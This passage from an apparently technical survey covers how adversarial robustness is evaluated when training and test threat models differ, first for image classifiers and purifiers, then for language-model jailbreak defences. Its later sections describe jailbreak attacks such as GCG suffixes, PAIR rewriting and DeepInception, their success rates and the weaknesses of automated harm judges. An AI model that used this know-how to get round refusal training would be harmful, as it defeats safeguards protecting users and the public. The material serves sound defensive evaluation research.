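| MSD | Tries a step in each norm and takes the worst | 306 | 53.0% | 42.6% |
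| E-AT | Attacks in L1 or L-infinity | 160 | 53.7% | 42.2% |

E-AT is their own method. It leaves out L2 because of the convex-hull argument, by which robustness in L1 and L-infinity should bring L2 robustness with it. It chooses L1 with probability

$$\frac{e_1}{e_1+e_\infty},$$

where $e_1$ and $e_\infty$ are the running error rates under the two attacks, so the norm with more errors gets more training. MAX, MSD and E-AT are too close to rank, since results varied by up to 0.8 points between random seeds, but E-AT takes about a third of MAX's time. With 15 epochs it reached 43.2%, practically the same as full MAX training from scratch (43.3%). An ordinary, non-robust network did not catch up even with 15 epochs. For the large L-infinity network, three epochs of E-AT raised union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% and lowered L-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%.

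Full retraining removes the doubt about undertraining, but a retrained rival can still be weaker at B than the original, as TRADES was at 16/255. An author who tuned the new method's settings for B should put similar effort into tuning the rival's. Retraining also has to be repeated for every new attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) considers defenders who keep learning of new attacks, and treats retraining from scratch on all known attacks each time as a trivial but compute-intensive baseline.

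### Scores that allow for attack difficulty

Testing several defences at many bounds produces dozens of accuracies, and authors usually want to reduce them to one number per defence. A plain average counts 20% accuracy under a mild attack the same as 20% under a severe one, even if 20% is the best anyone has achieved against the severe attack. Several scores correct for this by dividing by the accuracy of a strong reference model.

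*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* defines Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR). For an attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$ and a model $M$, it is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy that a network of fixed architecture reaches at a given perturbation size after adversarial training against the same attack. Training may use a different size from the test, because that sometimes gives a better result. For L-infinity on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the six ATA values fall from 84.6% at 1/255 to 12.9% at 32/255. Because these values are published, computing a model's UAR takes six attack runs and no training.

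mUAR is the mean UAR over L1, elastic deformation, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise. It leaves out L2 and L-infinity because most defences train on one of them, and designers should not train on the other six. When the L-infinity training size rose from 4/255 to 16/255, UAR for L-infinity rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but mUAR fell from 42.3 to 37.5, a drop that a test in the training norm would not have shown. The best L2-trained network had an mUAR of 50.7, and training for L2 and L-infinity together, at twice the compute, reached only 50.9.

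UAR gives little weight to perturbation sizes at which even the reference models do badly. In the L-infinity case, the largest size contributes 12.9 of the 362.8 points in the denominator, so a model that matches the references at the other five sizes and fails completely at this one still scores 96.4. A model with a newer architecture could also score above 100, because the reference models are ResNet-50s. The published ATA values come from attacks that aim at a random wrong class, so an author who runs AutoAttack, which accepts any wrong class, can't use them as the denominator.

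Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, propose a competitiveness ratio that divides attack by attack. Let $K$ be the set of test attacks, $\mathrm{acc}(h,P)$ the accuracy of model $h$ under attack $P$, and $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ the best accuracy of any model under that attack, which they estimate by adversarial training. Their average and worst-case versions are

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)} .$$

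The average competitiveness ratio divides a model's accuracy on each attack by the best model's accuracy on that attack, then averages the ratios, whereas UAR divides one sum of accuracies by another. With equal weights, an attack on which the best model reaches 10% accuracy therefore counts as much in the average competitiveness ratio as one on which it reaches 80%. The average can also weight each attack by how often an attacker would use it.

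Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at twenty strengths each. The models did decently on average, but in the worst case every one did worse than random guessing. How alarming that is depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, since a model's worst result will usually come at or near the top of the strength range.

They also define a stability constant, which measures how steeply accuracy changes near the training attacks:

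$$L_\alpha(h)=\max_{\substack{P_1\in K_{\text{train}},\;P_2\in K\\ 0<|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|\le\alpha}}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}.$$

Here $K_{\text{train}}$ contains the attacks known to the designers, and $s$ is a measure of an attack's strength, such as its epsilon. For Singh and colleagues' large ConvNeXt, trained for 4/255, the constant over the sizes 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 is about 6.2 points per step of 1/255. Because a model that fails under every attack is perfectly stable, a small constant is desirable only in an accurate model.

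The Defense Optimality Index (DOI), which Scionis and colleagues introduced in July 2026, needs no choice of epsilon. Let $d(x;f)$ be the smallest perturbation that their attacks find for picture $x$ and model $f$. The defence frontier is an imaginary model that takes the largest of these distances for each picture:

$$d^*(x)=\max_{f} d(x;f),\qquad \mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon^*}\rho(\varepsilon;f)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon^*}\rho^*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

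$\rho$ and $\rho^*$ are the robustness curves of the model and the frontier, and $\varepsilon^*$ is the perturbation size at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. The area under a robustness curve is the mean distance, so the index is the model's mean distance divided by the frontier's.

In the ten-image example used earlier for robustness curves, suppose the two lists of distances give the images in the same order. Model A then has a mean distance of 9.1, model B 11.2 and the frontier 11.6. The DOI is 78% for A and 97% for B, although A is 10 percentage points more accurate at the training bound.

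Maini's and Wang's CIFAR-10 models show the same reversal on real data. Wang's is 11 percentage points more accurate at L2 0.5, but Maini's has the higher L2 index, 60.4% against 59.5%. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz's model has the highest L-infinity accuracy at 4/255 but only the fourth-highest index.

Adding a strong model to the pool lowers the other models' percentages without changing their order, since all share the same denominator. Stronger attacks, however, can change the order or even raise a score. When the attack budget tripled under L0, Maini's index rose from 60.8% to 64.6% because the frontier shrank more than Maini's distances did. With the same increase, the index of the weaker of Zhong's two L0 models fell from 60.3% to 56.8%.

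### How the choice of score can decide the winner

The following example is invented. Two defences, P and Q, face three attacks on the same ten images.

| Attack | Images P gets right | Images Q gets right | Accuracy of P | Accuracy of Q | Best matched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1 to 7 | 3 to 8 | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| L2 | 1 to 8 | 3 to 9 | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| L1 | 1 and 2 | 1 to 3 | 20% | 30% | 30% |

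Four reasonable scores split evenly on which defence is better.

| Score | P | Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 56.7% | 53.3% | P |
| Worst single attack | 20% | 30% | Q |
| Union accuracy | 20% | 10% | P |
| Average competitiveness ratio | 81.0% | 84.3% | Q |

P's average doesn't show how badly it does against L1. Q's worst-case figure of 30% applies only if the attacker uses the same attack on every image. An attacker who can choose a different attack for each image breaks nine of the ten, since only image 3 withstands all three attacks. Union accuracy accounts for this, but it doesn't show which attacks caused the failures. Adding attacks can also lower it but never raise it, so union figures from papers that used different sets of attacks are not comparable.

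Q leads on the competitiveness ratio because it scores 100 for L1, which corresponds to 30% accuracy. If the sum of the three accuracies were divided by the sum of the best accuracies, as UAR does for the sizes of one attack, P would be ahead again, with 85% to Q's 80%.

Similar reversals happen with trained networks. When Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, SAT had the better average accuracy over the three norms (54.2% against 53.4% for MAX), but MAX had the better union accuracy (44.0% against 40.4%). An author should therefore choose the score before seeing the results and report the separate accuracies alongside it. Union accuracy fits best if the claim concerns an attacker who is free to choose the attack.

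### Defences without a training bound

Some defences are not trained for any perturbation bound. In purification, a generative model tries to remove the perturbation from an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Neither network is trained on adversarial examples, so every threat model is, at least nominally, unseen.

The best-known example is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in small steps. DiffPure first adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the attacked picture $x_{\text{adv}}$:

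$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{\text{adv}}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally along with the perturbation. A larger time $t$, between 0 and 1, adds more noise because $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the picture's content.

Two theorems support this account, but neither proves that purification works. One shows that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures move closer together as noise increases. The other gives an upper limit on the L2 distance between the original and the purified picture. This limit is smallest when $t=0$, where it equals the size of the perturbation, so the theorem explains why too much noise does harm but doesn't show that some noise helps.

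Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with other defences under three attacks on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-50 classifiers. The figures for the other defences come from the papers that introduced them. An asterisk marks a threat model that was used to train the defence.

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 1.0 | StAdv 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0%* | 19.2% | 4.8% |
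| Adversarial training, L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8%* | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training, StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9%* |
| Perceptual training (PAT) | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| Adv. CRAIG | 83.2% | 40.0% | 33.9% | 49.6% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which Laidlaw and colleagues published in 2021, is a compromise between purification and training for one norm. Its training bound uses LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, and is meant to include many kinds of small visible change. In the table, PAT is less robust than each model trained for one norm against the attack that model was trained for, but much more robust against the attack on which that model does worst. Adv. CRAIG, another method meant for unseen threats, has similar results.

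PAT looks less impressive compared with networks trained for several norms. Croce and Hein tested it against eight attacks that none of the models had trained on: sparse L0 changes, patches, frames, fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic deformation and JPEG.

| Training | Average over eight attacks | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| L1 | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| PAT | 33.9% | 8.0% |
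| MAX | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| E-AT | 40.4% | 15.9% |

Two of the eight attacks are closer to E-AT's training than the others. L0 perturbations resemble L1 ones, and the JPEG attack applies an L-infinity limit to the numbers that encode the picture. Without those two, E-AT's average lead over PAT shrinks from 6.5 points to 1.9. The difference in architecture may also affect the comparison, since the PAT model is a ResNet-50 and the others are WideResNets. Still, training for several norms takes little compute, so any paper about unseen attacks ought to include it as a baseline, but the DiffPure table does not.

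*Position* (2024) judged that defences designed for unforeseen attacks were still not reasonably robust to a wide variety of them. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) repeated this judgement but relied on Dai and colleagues for it, so it adds no independent measurement.

### Whether the baselines were fair

Nie and colleagues report that DiffPure beats PAT and the other methods for unseen threats by 30, 36 and 5.4 points under the three attacks. The entries with asterisks allow a stricter comparison, because each is a matched baseline for its column. DiffPure leads these baselines by 21.0 points for L-infinity, 23.1 for L2 and 1.1 for StAdv. With 512 test images, the sampling error is about two points, so the StAdv result is a tie.

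The matched baselines for the other two columns were not the best available. Elsewhere in the same paper, DiffPure is compared with stronger adversarially trained networks from RobustBench that have the same architecture and were trained without extra images.

| Attack and architecture | Best rival trained for that norm | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 65.2% | 70.6% |
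| L2 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 78.3% | 78.6% |
| L2 0.5, WideResNet-70-16 | 80.9% | 80.6% |

Against these models, purification's L-infinity lead falls to 5.4 points and its L2 lead disappears, though the L2 perturbation size is smaller than in the earlier table. Single-bound baselines were a fair way to show that ordinary adversarial training works badly on bounds it wasn't trained for, but they are less useful for measuring how much better purification is than the best model for a known bound.

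DiffPure's threat models may also not have been truly unseen, because the defence has an adjustable noise level whose best value depends on the attack. Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy at several noise levels under L-infinity, L2 and StAdv, and found the best diffusion times between 0.075 and 0.15. The unseen-threat table uses 0.125, while the separate L-infinity and L2 comparisons on CIFAR-10 use 0.1 and 0.075. If the measurements guided those choices, the designers tuned the defence against the attacks in the table, even though no network trained on them. A cleaner test would fix the noise level first and then add an attack that nobody had tried. A colour attack would be a good choice, since Nie and colleagues say that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions.

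*Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* (Blau, Kawar and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar purifier and also reports better results than leading defences under various threat models. The purifier adds noise up to step 140 of a diffusion process that normally has about 1,000 steps, then removes the noise in strides of ten steps. The paper tests it on CIFAR-10 under four bounds: L-infinity 8/255 and 16/255, and L2 1 and 2. Although the paper calls the defence "threat model-agnostic", these tests include no spatial or colour changes. At 16/255, the true class of some pictures is also again in doubt.

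Blau and colleagues summarise each defence by two averages, one over all the attacks and one over only the attacks it was not trained on. The second average is an unfair comparison of how well defences generalise, because it can cover different attacks for each one. Applied to the DiffPure table, it gives the L2-trained network 23.7% over L-infinity and StAdv, and PAT 37.2% over all three attacks, a lead of 13.5 points for PAT. When both models are averaged over all three attacks, PAT's lead is 5.5 points. A fairer version would average over attacks that no defence in the table was trained on.

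### How far to trust the purification figures

Purifiers are hard to attack properly because their output is random and the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps. Storing those steps takes too much memory, so earlier evaluations often used approximate gradients. Nie and colleagues instead recovered the gradient by solving a second differential equation, which needs little memory, and averaged it over 20 random runs. At L-infinity 8/255, one version of DiffPure had 81.4% accuracy under the older approximate attack and 70.6% under AutoAttack with the new gradients.

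That improved the testing, but it also means that the choice of attack alone had accounted for eleven points. Some of the attacks Blau and colleagues used are weaker still. In their "grey-box" setting, the attacker knows the classifier but not the purifier, and they acknowledge that perturbations made this way are necessarily suboptimal.

In the DiffPure paper, when Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one based on the same diffusion model, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They take this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, but it could also mean that randomness makes the attack fail. Averaging the attacker's gradient over many more than 20 runs would help to separate the two explanations, because a genuine defence should lose little robust accuracy when the gradient estimate improves.

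DiffPure's accuracy also falls surprisingly little as perturbation size increases. It scores 78.6% at L2 0.5 and 70.9% at L2 1.0, whereas the L2-trained ResNet-18 of Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal lost about half its accuracy over the same range. The two DiffPure figures come from different classifiers and noise levels, so they are only weak evidence of this pattern. A full robustness curve would be more informative, especially if it included perturbations large enough that every defence must fail.

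Later evidence suggests that the 2022 figures are too optimistic for purifiers in general. In 2026, transfer attacks by Wang, Zheng and colleagues usually fooled purifiers at half the L-infinity perturbation size used in the DiffPure table. They did not retest DiffPure on CIFAR-10, so their results don't correct any entry in that table. But DiffPure's 70.0% is an upper estimate from a 2022 attack, and anyone who wants to use it as the baseline in a new table should first rerun the defence with a current adaptive attack.

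## Language models, where the bound is a token count or an embedding distance

Evaluators can test an image purifier at L-infinity 8/255 even if nobody trained it for that bound, but text has no equivalent setting. A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and developers usually train it to refuse requests for harmful content. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such content anyway. Evaluators usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

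Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* why researchers have not agreed on an epsilon for jailbreaks. A large enough change to a picture can change its correct label, so image research needs a bound that keeps the label the same. Instructions for a crime are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so nothing in the task limits how much an attacker can change the prompt.

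### Four substitutes for epsilon

In practice, experiments still limit the attacker, but in several different units.

| Unit | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens added | A suffix of at most 20 tokens | Rewriting the request itself |
| Embedding distance | 10% of the average embedding size, for each token | Adding or exchanging tokens |
| Attempts | Ten answers per prompt | Any limit on the prompt |
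| Attack family | Prompts from one attack program | Every other program |

An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a token internally. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, define the token and embedding bounds side by side. For a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$, the two permitted sets are

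$$T_{\text{suffix}}(x)=\{\delta: x;\delta\in V^{n+m}\},\qquad T_{\text{cont}}(x)=\{\delta:\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon\ \text{for every token } i\}.$$

In the suffix set, $\delta$ is a string of $m$ tokens placed after the prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ suffixes of length 20. In the embedding set, $\delta$ shifts the vector of each existing token by at most $\epsilon$, usually to a point that doesn't correspond to any token.

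A bound in one norm can be converted to a bound in another because both norms measure the same list of changes. Token and embedding bounds don't convert this way, because neither set of perturbations contains the other. Adding a suffix makes the prompt longer, which no perturbation in the embedding set can do. Replacing one token with another usually falls outside the embedding set too. The distance between two vectors of equal length is within 10% of that length only if the angle between them is below 6 degrees, and few pairs of tokens are likely to be that similar. Which replacements fit would also depend on the model, since each model learns its own embeddings.

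*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) links the embedding radius used in training to suffix attacks on the input, but it does so for a linear model. In that model, a matrix turns inputs into embeddings and stretches distances by calculable amounts. Real prompts are discrete, so the calculation doesn't convert a released model's embedding radius into a number of tokens.

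The rate of harmful answers over ten attempts cannot be calculated reliably from the rate for one attempt, because answers to the same prompt are rarely independent. If they were independent and each had a 5% chance of being harmful, ten answers would include at least one harmful one 40% of the time. The same model could therefore score 5% in a paper that allows one attempt and 40% in a paper that allows ten.

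An attack family is limited by the prompts a program produces rather than by a numerical bound, and a newer version of the program may produce different prompts.

### What released models were trained against

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced R2D2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on discrete token attacks, in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests with a standard way of scoring the answers. The attacks came from GCG, an automated search for token sequences that make a harmful answer more likely. Because GCG needed about 20 minutes per prompt, Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved eight of them slightly at each of 500 training steps. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool. The loss rewarded refusals, penalised the harmful answer and included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

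GCG succeeded against R2D2 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Mazeika and colleagues found smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. Their list of training settings omits the suffix length, so an evaluator who needs the training bound in tokens has to look elsewhere, starting with the code.

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with small shifts in embedding space. Their methods, CAT and CAPO, use different losses but the same kind of L2 bound, set relative to the average size of a model's token embeddings. The bound was 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B. Although Gemma and Phi-3-Mini have the same relative bound, it corresponds to different absolute distances in different embedding spaces.

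They then tested the models on 40 HarmBench requests, using discrete attacks that the training had not included. PAIR succeeded on 4 requests (10%) against Zephyr trained with CAT and on 16 (40%) against R2D2. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and neither model had trained on PAIR. PAIR still had high success rates against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B trained with CAT. No attack in the main comparison succeeded against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO, but with only 40 requests, the true success rate could still be several per cent.

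Robustness to embedding shifts therefore carries over to token attacks, at least sometimes. Fine-tuning Gemma the same way without the shifts brought no gain, which is good evidence that the shifts matter. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under embedding attacks and under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation is based on only about four models, which is too few to justify using one loss as a substitute for the other.

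The retest also showed that R2D2's refusals depended on writing style. R2D2 refused to tell a story when the request was phrased as a command, like the harmful prompts it had trained on, but told one when asked in another style. Its answers to harmful requests varied with style in the same way. Standard tests had missed this because they checked safety with the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation, and usefulness mostly without it. A fair comparison needs the same template for the safety and usefulness tests, and requests in several styles.

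*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) perturbs the residual stream, the vectors that each layer passes to the next, within an L2 bound. The perturbation is chosen to elicit a particular harmful answer. An epsilon in the residual stream is not comparable with one at the embeddings, because the layers in between can magnify or shrink a perturbation. Rando and colleagues place latent-space training among several approaches whose security nobody can quantify formally, and note that the original evaluations of some of these defences overestimated their robustness.

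Newer methods combine token and embedding bounds. MixAT, a 2025 method summarised in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), adds some discrete attacks to embedding-space training with a similar running time. Its training bound needs two entries, one for the embedding radius and one for the token attacks.

### Training on short suffixes and testing on long ones

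A change in suffix length is the closest counterpart to a change in epsilon under a fixed norm, because a limit of "at most $m$ tokens" permits everything that a smaller limit does. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) concluded that training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt M$ is enough to resist suffixes of length $M$.

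Their proof concerns a much simpler system. A prompt consists of $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and one unsolved query, and a transformer with a single linear attention layer predicts the answer. The attacker adds $M$ more examples and may shift each by up to epsilon in L2. If $d$ is the number of values in an example, the model's expected error under attack is at most

$$C_1\,d+C_2\,\frac{d^2}{N}+C_3\,N^2\,r^4,\qquad r=\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}.$$

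Here $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants, and only the last term depends on the suffix lengths. That term stays the same if the training length grows as the square root of the test length, for example if the training length doubles when the test length quadruples.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- Neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt. A 120-token suffix after a one-sentence request strains this.
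- Epsilon grows like $\sqrt d$, so a perturbation can be about as large as the example itself.
- Training minimises a formula that lies above the true adversarial loss, starts from specially chosen weights and continues indefinitely.
- The attacker wants any large error, whereas a jailbreak aims at a particular kind of answer.

The limit is also too loose to show that the model is robust. It is always more than twice the total variance of an example's values, while a model that answers zero to every query has an error of half that variance. The theory describes how the limit grows with suffix length, so the square root of 120, about 11, is not a recommended training length for attacks of 120 tokens.

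Fu and colleagues trained five open models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on GCG suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests, using five suffix attacks at eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens. An attack counted as successful if an automated judge classified any of ten answers as harmful. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the attack success rate by at least 30% in every suffix experiment.

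They also trained a larger model, Vicuna-13B, at two lengths. The table gives GCG's success rate for each test length.

| Training suffix | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| 5 tokens | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 55% | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 7% |

Testing the 5-token model only at its training length would give an attack success rate of 11%, while testing it at 100 tokens would give 70%. The 20-token model's rate instead falls from 12% to 7% as the suffixes get longer. But an attacker allowed at most 120 tokens could also use the 5-token suffixes, so the rate for that bound is at least 12%. Attacks that succeed under one limit should also count under larger limits, as they do on a robustness curve for images.

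For the five main models, Fu and colleagues correlated the success rate with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. Under GCG the correlation was above 0.7 for every model. Other attacks gave mixed results. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.76 under GCG and between −0.12 and 0.26 under the other four attacks, none of them statistically significant. Two of those attacks, AmpleGCG and AutoDAN, hardly ever succeeded after training, which left little variation to explain. (This AutoDAN is by Zhu and colleagues. Xhonneux and colleagues used a different attack with the same name, by Liu and colleagues.)

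A positive correlation doesn't show that the square root is the right form. Success generally rises with test length and falls with training length, so it would probably correlate with the plain ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ too. For Vicuna-13B, the success rate is 30% when training on 5 tokens and testing on 20, but 6% when training on 20 and testing on 80, although the plain ratio is the same. Training and testing on 5 tokens gives the same square-root ratio as training on 20 and testing on 80, and the success rates are closer, at 11% and 6%. The square root fits better, but one model and two comparisons can't establish an exponent. The p-values are also too low, because the 48 points for each model and attack come from only six trained networks.

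A longer training suffix did not always help against other attacks. Under BEAST, Mistral-7B trained on 30-token suffixes did worse than the version trained on 20-token suffixes at all eight test lengths.

Fu and colleagues also compared their models with released checkpoints from Circuit Breakers, another jailbreak defence. On Mistral-7B, GCG succeeded 20% to 28% of the time against the checkpoint and 6% to 11% against their 20-token model. BEAST is the fairer test because their model was trained on GCG. It succeeded 19% to 27% of the time against the checkpoint and 8% to 13% against their model. On Llama-3-8B, the two defences were about equal.

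Training on 50 tokens took 18 to 20 hours, compared with 12 to 14 hours for 20 tokens. It is therefore feasible for an author whose attack uses 50 tokens to train a baseline for that length instead of relying on the square-root relation.

### A change of attack family

Suffix length is not a useful guide when the attack adds no suffix. Fu and colleagues tested two of their models against PAIR and against DeepInception, which uses a fixed prompt written by people. The columns give the training length in tokens.

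| Attack and model | No training | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 50% | 44% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 19% | 24% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suffix training helps against PAIR, but training on longer suffixes doesn't help further. Training on 20-token suffixes was enough to reduce DeepInception's success rate to zero. That result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because DeepInception uses a fixed prompt that can't adapt to the defence.

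*CHASE* (2026) isolates the effect of the attack family used in training. It trains a defender on prompts that an attacking model learned to write by reinforcement learning, then repeats the procedure with prompts from PAIR. The PAIR-trained defender improved sharply against PAIR but much less against other families. It reduced attack success rates by a mean of 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the original defender. *CHASE* takes this as evidence against the explanation that any sufficiently diverse set of attacks would work. But prompts from PAIR alone are a poor test of that explanation, and a mixture of several existing families would be a better one.

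*AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, seems to contradict this. Trained only on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. With human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks also in the training data, it rejected 96.6%. Both versions refused about 10% of the harmless requests in a test for excessive caution. The two papers use different defences and attacks, so each result could be right for its own setting. Testing AttentionSwitch against an adaptive attack would be more informative than testing it against another fixed family of attacks.

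### When failure against another family is a break

Under the stated-bound rule, a successful PAIR attack doesn't break a defence whose designers claim only that it resists suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Designers of jailbreak defences often claim more. If they say a model resists jailbreaks in general, every attack family is inside the stated threat model, and a high success rate for any of them contradicts the claim. Designers who trained on one family can't narrow the claim after an attack has succeeded.

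R2D2 is a less clear case. Mazeika and colleagues claimed that it greatly improved robustness across a wide range of attacks. PAIR's 40% success rate would contradict that claim only if the same model without R2D2 training resisted PAIR about as well. They had also reported that R2D2 was weak against PAIR. The retest shows that R2D2's protection is limited, but it does not break the defence.

One objection to an unlimited threat model is that it makes breaks too easy. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplies. The output is harmful, but the attacker learns nothing. It seems reasonable to exclude attacks that already contain the harmful content, as long as the rule is public before testing starts. Designers can also make a general claim falsifiable by adding numbers, such as "no attack succeeds on more than 10% of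 these 200 requests with ten answers each".

Rando and colleagues recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems for research that aims at scientific understanding. Suffixes of a fixed maximum length are a good candidate, because the permitted set is exactly defined and anyone can check whether an attack stayed inside it. Fu and colleagues' PAIR results suggest that solving such a sub-problem may do little for real users. For real-world security, Rando and colleagues still see value in attacks on loosely defined problems when the potential harm is clear.

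### Automated judges of harmful output

A program can score an image classifier by comparing two labels, but scoring a language model's answer requires deciding whether it is harmful, and most papers leave that decision to another language model. Mazeika and colleagues compared several judges with human labels.

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| AdvBench, which mainly detects refusals | 69.9% |
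| Llama Guard | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 with an earlier paper's instructions | 88.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 93.2% |

Even 93% is low for measuring a strong defence. Suppose a judge makes 7% errors on both harmful and harmless answers, and the true success rate is 5%. The measured rate is then 11.3%, more than twice the true one. Counting a success if any of ten answers looks harmful makes false alarms more common. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, with independent errors, would give a perfectly safe model a measured success rate of 9.6%. Some of the 6% to 12% that remained for the 20-token Vicuna-13B could be false alarms, and the only way to check is to read the flagged answers.

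The measured success rate also depends on the length of the model's output. Mazeika and colleagues found that output length could change success rates by up to 30% under older metrics that search for particular phrases, so they fixed it at 512 tokens. They also generated one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. Fu and colleagues used a HarmBench classifier but generated ten answers per prompt, so R2D2's 5.9% is not comparable with any figure in their tables.

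The choice of judge can change which model looks weakest. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models. Llama-3.1-8B appeared most vulnerable under a rule-based judge, while Mistral-7B appeared most vulnerable under a judge that assessed the content of the answers. Using several judges does not fully solve this problem, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and still contradicted the human labels.

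Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, which penalises a defence that makes the model produce harmless nonsense. An attack may also fool both the model and the judge, so that a harmful answer counts as safe. The most serious problem arises when a defence filters its output with the same judge that the evaluation uses. Such a defence gets a perfect score by definition, as Rando and colleagues point out, even if the judge misses harmful answers. Evaluators should therefore score all the defences with a judge that none of them used, and have people check a sample of answers from each, including some the judge marked as safe.

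## Reporting a mismatch and handling it in peer review

A reader can't interpret a mismatched experiment without knowing both the training bound and the attack bound, and reviewers are usually the first outsiders who can ask for them. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers score a paper, its authors send a short response, and the reviewers may then change their scores. An area chair sums up the discussion in a meta-review. The public records from 2019 and 2020 include all of these, so readers can follow some objections about perturbation bounds to their outcome. The proceedings contain only accepted papers, though, so this record probably makes authors' answers look more successful than they usually are. There are also too few exchanges to show how often reviewers notice a mismatch.

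### An objection to 2/255 on ImageNet

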